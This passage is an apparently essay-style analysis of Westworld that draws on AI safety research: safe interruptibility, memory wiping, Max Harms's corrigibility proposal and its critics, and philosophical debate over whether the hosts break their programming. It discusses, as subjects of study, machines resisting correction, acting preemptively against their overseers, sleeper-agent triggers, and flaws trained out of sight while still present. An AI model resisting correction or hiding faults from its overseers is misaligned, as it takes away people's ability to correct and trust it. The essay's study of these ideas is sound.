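
Delos handles the same problem by wiping the hosts' memories. A host that can't remember being frozen can't learn to avoid the person who froze it. As long as the wipe works, it has much the same effect as safe interruptibility.

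Orseau and Armstrong's robot can remember every interruption, because the memory doesn't change how it values its options. Delos instead keeps hosts ignorant by wiping their memories, and this fails when the old memories come back, as they do with the reveries. Maeve, for example, still knew the countdown after her memory was wiped, and she had probably picked it up from Elsie.

Orseau and Armstrong considered deleting records too, but they warn in a footnote that removing the interrupted episodes from a robot's history is likely to introduce a bias of its own. In the warehouse example, if the owners deleted every rainy trip, the robot would have records only of dry weather and would go outside without accounting for rain.

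Mark Riedl, the AI researcher whom Conn interviewed about the series, doesn't think a robot that learns by trial and error would feel pain. A penalty would be more like losing points in a computer game, and if staff wiped the robot's memory completely each night, it would be as though nothing had happened. But he warns that a robot with leftover memories might act preemptively against people who had hurt it. A robot that understood its actions only as points gained and lost could plan ahead to cut its losses "in the most cost-effective way possible", which might mean stopping those people.

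A host could attack a guest without being conscious or wanting revenge, because it had learned that guests cause damage. Riedl added in 2016 that no robot would be capable enough to be an immediate concern for the foreseeable future. Conn suggests that the hosts may be more dangerous than the robots Riedl describes because, unlike those robots, they understand what people have been doing to them for decades.

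The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Conn also interviewed, thought the hosts were plainly conscious, since the series shows them feeling pain and reasoning about their situation. Of a mind as complex and brain-like as theirs, he asked, "would it also be so easily controllable?" He offered no argument beyond the question, but it is a fair one, since three or four words can stop a host in the middle of a sentence.

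Simon Stringer, who directed a centre for theoretical neuroscience and AI at Oxford, had similar doubts. Nautilus' *Westworld Is Strikingly Real* (2016) asked him whether engineers could set strict limits on an AI that could recall its memories and modify its own programming. He answered that it was difficult to say what sort of control people might have. His research aimed at machines that understood the world, and he expected them to be autonomous and unpredictable.

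Neither man had tested anything of the kind, and complexity alone doesn't rule out control. Ford controls the hosts' minds effectively for decades, but his method relies on knowing them better than they know themselves, which might not be possible with Stringer's unpredictable machines.

### Corrigibility as an AI's only goal

The designs so far are all attempts to make a machine with some other job accept correction as well. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks combining the two is the mistake. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI models whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them.

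In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms argues for giving such an AI no other values, not even a rule against causing harm, because any other goal would give it a reason to stay switched on. An AI that also had the goal of curing cancer, for example, would sometimes have to choose between pursuing a cure and accepting correction, and it might choose the cure.

Delos does the reverse, giving each host a cornerstone and a core drive first and adding obedience afterwards. Harms would expect this to cause trouble even if every command worked, because the drive that makes Maeve a convincing mother also gives her a reason to disobey.

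Harms also hopes that an imperfect version of his AI would be useful. If it cared about something close to people's ability to correct it, it might point out its own flaws, and engineers could fix them and try again. Researchers picture this as a basin of attraction. An AI that started out nearly corrigible would become fully corrigible after enough repairs, just as a ball placed anywhere inside a basin rolls to the bottom.

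Jeremy Gillen, who used to work at the same institute, debated the proposal with Harms in November 2025. They agreed on a lot, including that corrigibility would be a good goal. In his essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, published that December, Gillen describes the hoped-for process as ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, understand what went wrong, and devise a fix. He doubts this would work for an AI, because nobody has a theory of why an AI goes wrong comparable to the theory of engines an engineer can consult when an engine makes a grinding noise.

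Harms accepts much of this. He has said that people who don't understand a fault may train the AI until the fault stops showing, then release it with the fault still there. Elsie does something very similar when she adjusts Maeve's settings in "Chestnut". The adjustment removes the only sign Delos had that something was wrong, while Maeve's memories keep coming back.

Five days after LessWrong posted the debate, Harms published an essay there called *Serious Flaws in CAST* (CAST is his abbreviation for the proposal). He has conceded that a small change to a mind may not produce a small change in how corrigible it is, and that large redesigns could take an AI out of the basin. According to Wiblin's summary of the October interview, nobody had yet run a training experiment or built a benchmark to test the idea. Harms called the plan "extremely dangerous" and said it would be wiser to slow down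 AI development. The wider argument continued in March 2026, when Zack M. Davis posted *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, about the principles Anthropic has written for its AI model Claude.

Another objection concerns the people in charge. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies to a critic who thought no AI could please safety researchers, because they call it dangerous if it fights attempts to change its values and say anyone can turn it evil if it doesn't. The essay answers that researchers had been asking for almost a decade for AIs that don't fight back, so they hadn't invented the demand to suit the latest result. This addresses the charge of inconsistency, but an AI that doesn't fight back could still be turned evil.

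Bernard illustrates that danger when he obeys Ford, who has the most authority over him, and kills Theresa against his will. A moral rule that he couldn't set aside might have saved her. But it would also have given him grounds to refuse a technician who thought the rule was faulty and wanted to change it, and Harms sees this as the problem with such rules. His proposal leaves moral judgement to the people whom the AI obeys, so somebody has to choose those people well and be able to replace them. Delos's board wanted to replace Ford but delayed for fear of losing its data, and he was still in charge when he had Theresa killed.

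## Whether the hosts break their programming or follow another script

Maeve resists correction in the ways that corrigibility researchers worry about. But in the first season's finale, "The Bicameral Mind", she learns that her plan to recruit allies and leave the park is a storyline in her code. When a host defies Delos, a control may have failed, or somebody with enough authority may have given the host different instructions. Delos would need to know which, because stronger controls on hosts won't stop a person who is allowed to change those controls.

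Three questions help to tell the two apart:

1. Who wrote the behaviour?
2. Could the host have done otherwise?
3. Does the act fit the host's own reasons?

A host might follow somebody else's plan and be glad to, so whether it wants to do what it does is a separate question from whether it could do otherwise. The characters mostly argue about the second. In *Of Hosts and Men*, Jaquet and Cova (2018) observe that every conversation about free will in the series is about whether hosts are determined or could act otherwise.

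Whether a host could have done otherwise is also the hardest thing to establish. Nobody can rerun a person's decision to see if it comes out differently. Delos comes close with its loops, in which Dolores gives her replacement father the same answers she gave the old one. The major acts of rebellion don't repeat as closely, although Dolores shoots two of her makers, first Arnold and later Ford.

### Dolores shoots Arnold

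Arnold ordered the massacre before the park opened because he couldn't persuade Ford that Dolores was conscious. He had merged her with the murderous Wyatt, and the line about violent delights from *Romeo and Juliet* was the private phrase that triggered his own killing.

Dolores recovers the memory in pieces, according to Digital Trends. In "Trace Decay" she is travelling with William when she sees a buried town as it used to be, with a scientist teaching hosts to dance. Then she hears gunfire and sees herself shooting the hosts and holding the gun to her own head. In the next episode she finds Arnold in an office under the town's church. He tells her he is only a memory and can't help her, because she killed him.

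Arnold programmed Dolores to carry out the killings, and nothing suggests that she could have refused. As the rancher's daughter, she had no reason to kill anybody. The killings may have suited Wyatt, who was part of her by then, but Arnold had added Wyatt for exactly this purpose. When someone gives a host a motive to make it perform a particular act, the motive is poor evidence that the act was the host's own.

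Arnold's method also conflicts with his reason for using it. He wanted to close the park because the hosts might be conscious, but he used the host he was most sure was conscious as a weapon.

More than thirty years later, Peter Abernathy whispers the same line to Dolores, and she repeats it to Maeve. VoegelinView's *Westworld Season 1* suggests that hearing it unlocks some self-determination. Favard compares it to *Battlestar Galactica*, an earlier series in which music that only androids can hear activates sleeper agents who had believed they were human. These ideas are nearly opposite, because an activated sleeper agent follows somebody else's orders. Maeve's behaviour fits VoegelinView's idea better, because she hears the line and goes back to work, troubled by memories she can't place, whereas Arnold used it to set off one act. Even so, if the phrase releases memories, a programmer must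 have made it do that.

### Dolores shoots Ford

Earlier in "The Bicameral Mind", Dolores tries to shoot the Man in Black and can't. He has been looking for a maze that he thinks is the park's deepest secret, and she leads him to a grave marked with her own name, which contains only a rusty toy maze. When he turns violent, she fights back and puts a gun to his head, but she can't pull the trigger even when he invites her to, and he stabs her. Teddy carries her to the sea, where she dies in his arms in front of an applauding audience. Ford wrote the scene to introduce his new narrative.

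Ford repairs Dolores in the workshop under the church. He tells her and Bernard how Arnold died, gives her the gun she used, and says that what she does next is up to her. After he leaves, she imagines talking with Arnold. Arnold had come to think of consciousness as a maze in which a host's choices lead it inward to itself, and Dolores realises that the voice she has been hearing is her own. The episode's title refers to a psychological hypothesis that ancient people heard their own thoughts as the voices of gods. She goes upstairs, shoots Ford in the back of the head as he finishes his speech, and starts shooting the guests.

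Ford supplied the gun, the audience and the memory most likely to give Dolores the idea of shooting him. He had presumably also removed whatever had stopped her from shooting the Man in Black, perhaps by making hosts register humans as hosts. But that only made the shooting possible, and this time nobody orders her to do it, at least aloud. She also has good reasons of her own, because she remembers decades of rape and murder in a park that Ford kept open. Unlike Wyatt's motives, these reasons come from things that happened to her.

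TVLine's *Westworld EPs Tackle Burning Finale Q* asked Nolan and Joy whether Dolores was still doing what her programmer wanted if Ford's narrative needed her to kill him. Nolan answered that dictating someone's actions is different from understanding them. He called Ford's killing a choice, unlike Arnold's death, but said Ford could tell it was coming.

The distinction between predicting a choice and causing it is sound. A man who knows that his friend will order soup hasn't made her order it. But Ford also arranged the circumstances of the choice and supplied the means to act on it, so Nolan's answer covers only part of what Ford did.

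Joy was less forthcoming at PaleyFest, a television festival, in March 2017. Asked whether Dolores had acted freely, she replied, "Isn't it more fun to just guess?", according to The Daily Dot. Kotaku Australia's *Westworld Creators Reveal Which Host Was The First To Use Free Will* cites the same Debussy piece playing at both killings as a sign that Dolores wasn't fully independent yet. The Week's *Westworld finale recap* calls Ford's death a re-enactment and the biggest loop of all.

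The repetition is weak evidence that the second killing was scripted. Nolan and Joy would also have made the two scenes look and sound alike if they wanted to contrast a killing on command with a killing by choice.

### Maeve leaves the train

Maeve recruits Hector in the ninth episode by telling him his future. She predicts that his gang will kill each other over a safe they have stolen. They do, and then she shows him that the safe is empty. Hector sees that somebody else has planned his life, and he agrees to go with her to the repair rooms.

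In the finale, Maeve is in Hector's position. She goes to cold storage to ask Bernard who let her wake herself up, but Felix has to repair him first. Bernard reads her code and finds her recent actions listed in order as a new storyline. Favard notes that the headings on the tablet include "coerce", "recruit" and finally "mainland infiltration". Maeve furiously tells Bernard, "These are my decisions. No one else's!" and carries on with the escape.

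Felix gives Maeve a piece of paper with her daughter's location in the park. She boards the train alone, looks at the paper, and sees a mother sitting with a little girl. She gets off just before the station loses power.

Maeve's escape was scripted, and Stolworthy (2017) names Ford as the writer in *Westworld showrunners confirm little-known fact about season 1 finale*. She also wanted to escape. We can't know whether she could have abandoned the script sooner, because she never tried.

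Maeve gets off the train even though the last heading on the tablet is "mainland infiltration", so the plan evidently couldn't force her to finish it. As Favard points out, the second season never returns to that plot. A hidden instruction might have sent her back, but it would have had to contradict the one on the tablet, and nothing in the scene requires it.

Nolan has been much more definite about this act than about Ford's killing. In the week of the finale, he told TVLine that it was "potentially the first real choice that she's ever made". Stolworthy reports that by PaleyFest, Nolan and Joy had confirmed that it was an act of free will.

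The camerawork also gives some evidence that Maeve's decision was her own. According to Kotaku Australia's *Westworld Creators Reveal What Maeve Was Thinking*, Nolan said the crew used a Steadicam, which keeps a moving camera smooth, while hosts followed their scripts, and switched to a handheld camera when a host acted freely, as Maeve does here. A sceptical reader commented that showrunners often say misleading things and may only want viewers to believe the decision was hers. That's fair, but the camerawork suggests that Nolan, who directed the episode, already intended the decision to be hers when he filmed it.

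Maeve's reason for going back still comes from Delos, since its staff wrote her love for the girl. Another of the site's readers reasonably replied that Delos may have coded the relationship, but Maeve then spent real time looking after the child, much as a foster parent would.

### The case that the hosts become free

*Westworld and Philosophy* (2018), edited by James B. South and Kimberly Engels, covers only the first season and includes a group of chapters on free will. In one of them, *A Place to Be Free*, Crabill begins with an essay in which Kant used the story of Eve to imagine how human autonomy began. When Eve ate the fruit, she discovered "a capacity to choose a way of life" instead of being bound to one, as other animals are. Maeve's decision on the train to turn back fits this well. She had been disobeying Delos for weeks because someone had programmed her to, and by turning back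 she disobeys that programmer too.

Spanakos (2018), in *Violent Births*, puts the decisive break at Dolores's shot. He draws on Frantz Fanon, a philosopher of anticolonial revolt who argued that colonised people couldn't become free without violence against the coloniser. Ford is a poor fit for the coloniser in this comparison, because Fanon was writing about people who had to take power from somebody who wanted to keep it, and Ford organised the violence himself. The Motion Picture Association's *Inside the Epic Finale of Westworld* describes his new narrative as an act of penitence in which he hands the park to the hosts.

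Later events strengthen the case that hosts can break their programming. Nolan said in TVLine's *Westworld EPs Dish Dolores' Decision, Ford's Plan, Other Parks And Season 2* (2016) that hosts have "very little autonomy" in the first season and would control their actions afterwards. In the second season, Dolores changes her mind and decides to save the hosts who have entered a virtual refuge, which Favard takes as a sign that hosts can change their own core drives. Bernard deletes a copy of Ford from his mind but keeps seeing him and taking his advice. He eventually realises that he has been imagining Ford and that the decisions were his own.

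### The case that somebody else is still in charge

The New Atlantis argues that if Ford wrote the uprising, the hosts didn't strictly choose it, so it can't show that they are free. They would still be a means to his ends, as they were to Delos's.

The argument that the hosts are following another script is convincing for most of those at the massacre. Joy told TVLine that the hosts who walk out of the woods had been in cold storage and aren't as aware as Dolores. Dolores's shot could therefore be free even if the attack around her isn't. Maeve's allies don't choose much either, because she has altered Hector's and Armistice's scripts, as somebody altered hers.

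A broader version of the argument doesn't depend on Ford. Everything a host does has causes in its code and its past, including Maeve's return, which follows from a memory and the sight of a child. Ford thinks the same is true of people. Bigliardi (2018), in a review of *Westworld and Philosophy*, praises a chapter by Michael Versteeg and Adam Barkman on how this view conflicts with Ford's behaviour. Ford denies that any threshold separates humans from hosts, yet he is obsessed with controlling hosts, and he dies so that some of them can become autonomous. This inconsistency doesn't make him wrong about causes.

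The second season's finale applies the same idea to guests. A system that has studied the guests says that surprisingly simple algorithms guide humans. Nolan said at a London screening in 2018 that the finale began with the proposition that humans don't have free will, according to Den of Geek. If that is true, saying the hosts lack free will doesn't distinguish them from humans.

Whether the hosts break their programming affects whether they can be blamed for what they do. Philosophy Talk's *The Philosophy of Westworld* describes the hosts as perfectly innocent because they lack free will. On that view, nobody could hold Dolores responsible for shooting guests, and a viewer who wants her to be free has to accept that she is responsible for the shootings.

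### Free in the way that people are

Compatibilists, philosophers who think an act can be both caused and free, would say that the argument so far sets too strict a standard for freedom. They would count Maeve's decision as free, even though it has causes, if those causes include her own reasons in the right way.

Marco Antonio Azevedo and Ana Azevedo apply this view to Maeve in a chapter excerpted on IAI, a philosophy website. They use the work of Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished wanting something from having a desire about one's own desires. A man who wants to punch his friend has a first-order desire. If he also wants to be rid of that desire, he has a second-order one. Frankfurt used the term "wantons" for beings with only first-order desires and "persons" for beings that care about what they want. A person acts freely when nobody coerces her and she acts on a desire she identifies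 with.

The Azevedos classify Hector and Armistice as wantons because they follow Maeve to the end without questioning the plan. The Azevedos think Maeve becomes a person when she gets off the train, after considering what she wants and what kind of mother she would be if she left.

The Azevedos stress that Maeve has two wishes and can satisfy only one, but this is weak evidence, because a tired, hungry dog also has to choose between sleeping and eating. The better evidence is that she cares what sort of mother she is, which they infer partly from Thandiwe Newton's expression as she watches the other family. Richards (2018), in *What is it like to be a host?*, warns that film gives no immediate access to a host's experience, and that neither hosts nor their creators are wholly reliable witnesses to it.

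Frankfurt's test may also imply, contrary to the Azevedos' view, that Maeve was already acting freely when she recruited Hector. They treat her escape as unfree because somebody scripted her desire for it. But the test depends on whether she identifies with the desire, wherever it came from, and she shouts at Bernard that the plan is hers.

Teddy shows that a host can also reject a desire someone has given it. When he tells Dolores that she has made him a monster, he is objecting to the character she gave him, which a wanton couldn't do.

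Other chapters that Bigliardi summarises use different arguments to reach similar conclusions. Crabill uses the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's idea of reflective distance, the gap between having an impulse and deciding whether to act on it. Kimberly Engels, following Jean-Paul Sartre, counts Maeve and the Man in Black as free because they gradually make themselves into who they are, even though both remain subject to cause and effect.

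Manipulation is the hard case for all of them. If Ford can choose a host's reasons, he can get the act he wants while the host sincerely feels that it's her own. Madeline Muntersbjorn helps limit this problem by arguing that hosts are less free than guests because Delos scripts most of their encounters to stop them from questioning their reality, not because they are machines. So it matters how much a host knows about where her reasons came from, and whether she can still change her mind once she knows.

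By this measure, Maeve's return is the freest of the four acts. She knows that staff wrote her love for her daughter and that somebody scripted her escape, and she chooses between the two. Dolores knows much of what Ford has done when she shoots him, although she has had little time to think about it. When Maeve recruits Hector, she doesn't yet know that the plan has an author. Dolores had no chance to question anything when she shot Arnold.

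### What failed at Delos

If the hosts follow scripts throughout, Delos's controls over them worked very well. The hosts obeyed whoever had the most authority, first Arnold and then Ford. The series would then be mainly about insiders whom nobody could check, and closer monitoring of the hosts would have achieved little.

Maeve's return is the most obvious scene that doesn't fit the view that the hosts are only following another script, but Ford's conversation with Dolores under the church doesn't fit it either. Ford could have commanded Dolores to kill him, as Arnold did, and he had recently made Bernard kill Theresa. If he only wanted to die when he had planned to, he didn't need to explain anything to Dolores or let her decide.

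If the hosts become free, the series is about minds that outgrow their design, and Delos would have had trouble even with an honest director. In the finale, Bernard accuses Ford of resetting hosts as soon as they show signs of consciousness, which implies that hosts had been showing these signs for years and the resets hid them. But the hosts who get furthest in the first season all have help. Ford gives them the reveries, Arnold built the maze for them, and somebody changes Maeve's settings and lets her wake herself. Hector doesn't have this help, and he gets only as far as the lift.

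The compatibilist account fits more of these scenes than the other two, because it allows Ford to create the opportunity and Dolores to decide what to do with it. It also makes Delos's treatment of the hosts itself a safety problem. Ford could leave a loaded gun with Dolores and be fairly confident that she would use it because she remembered what guests had done to her for thirty years, whereas a host with good memories of those years might have given it back.
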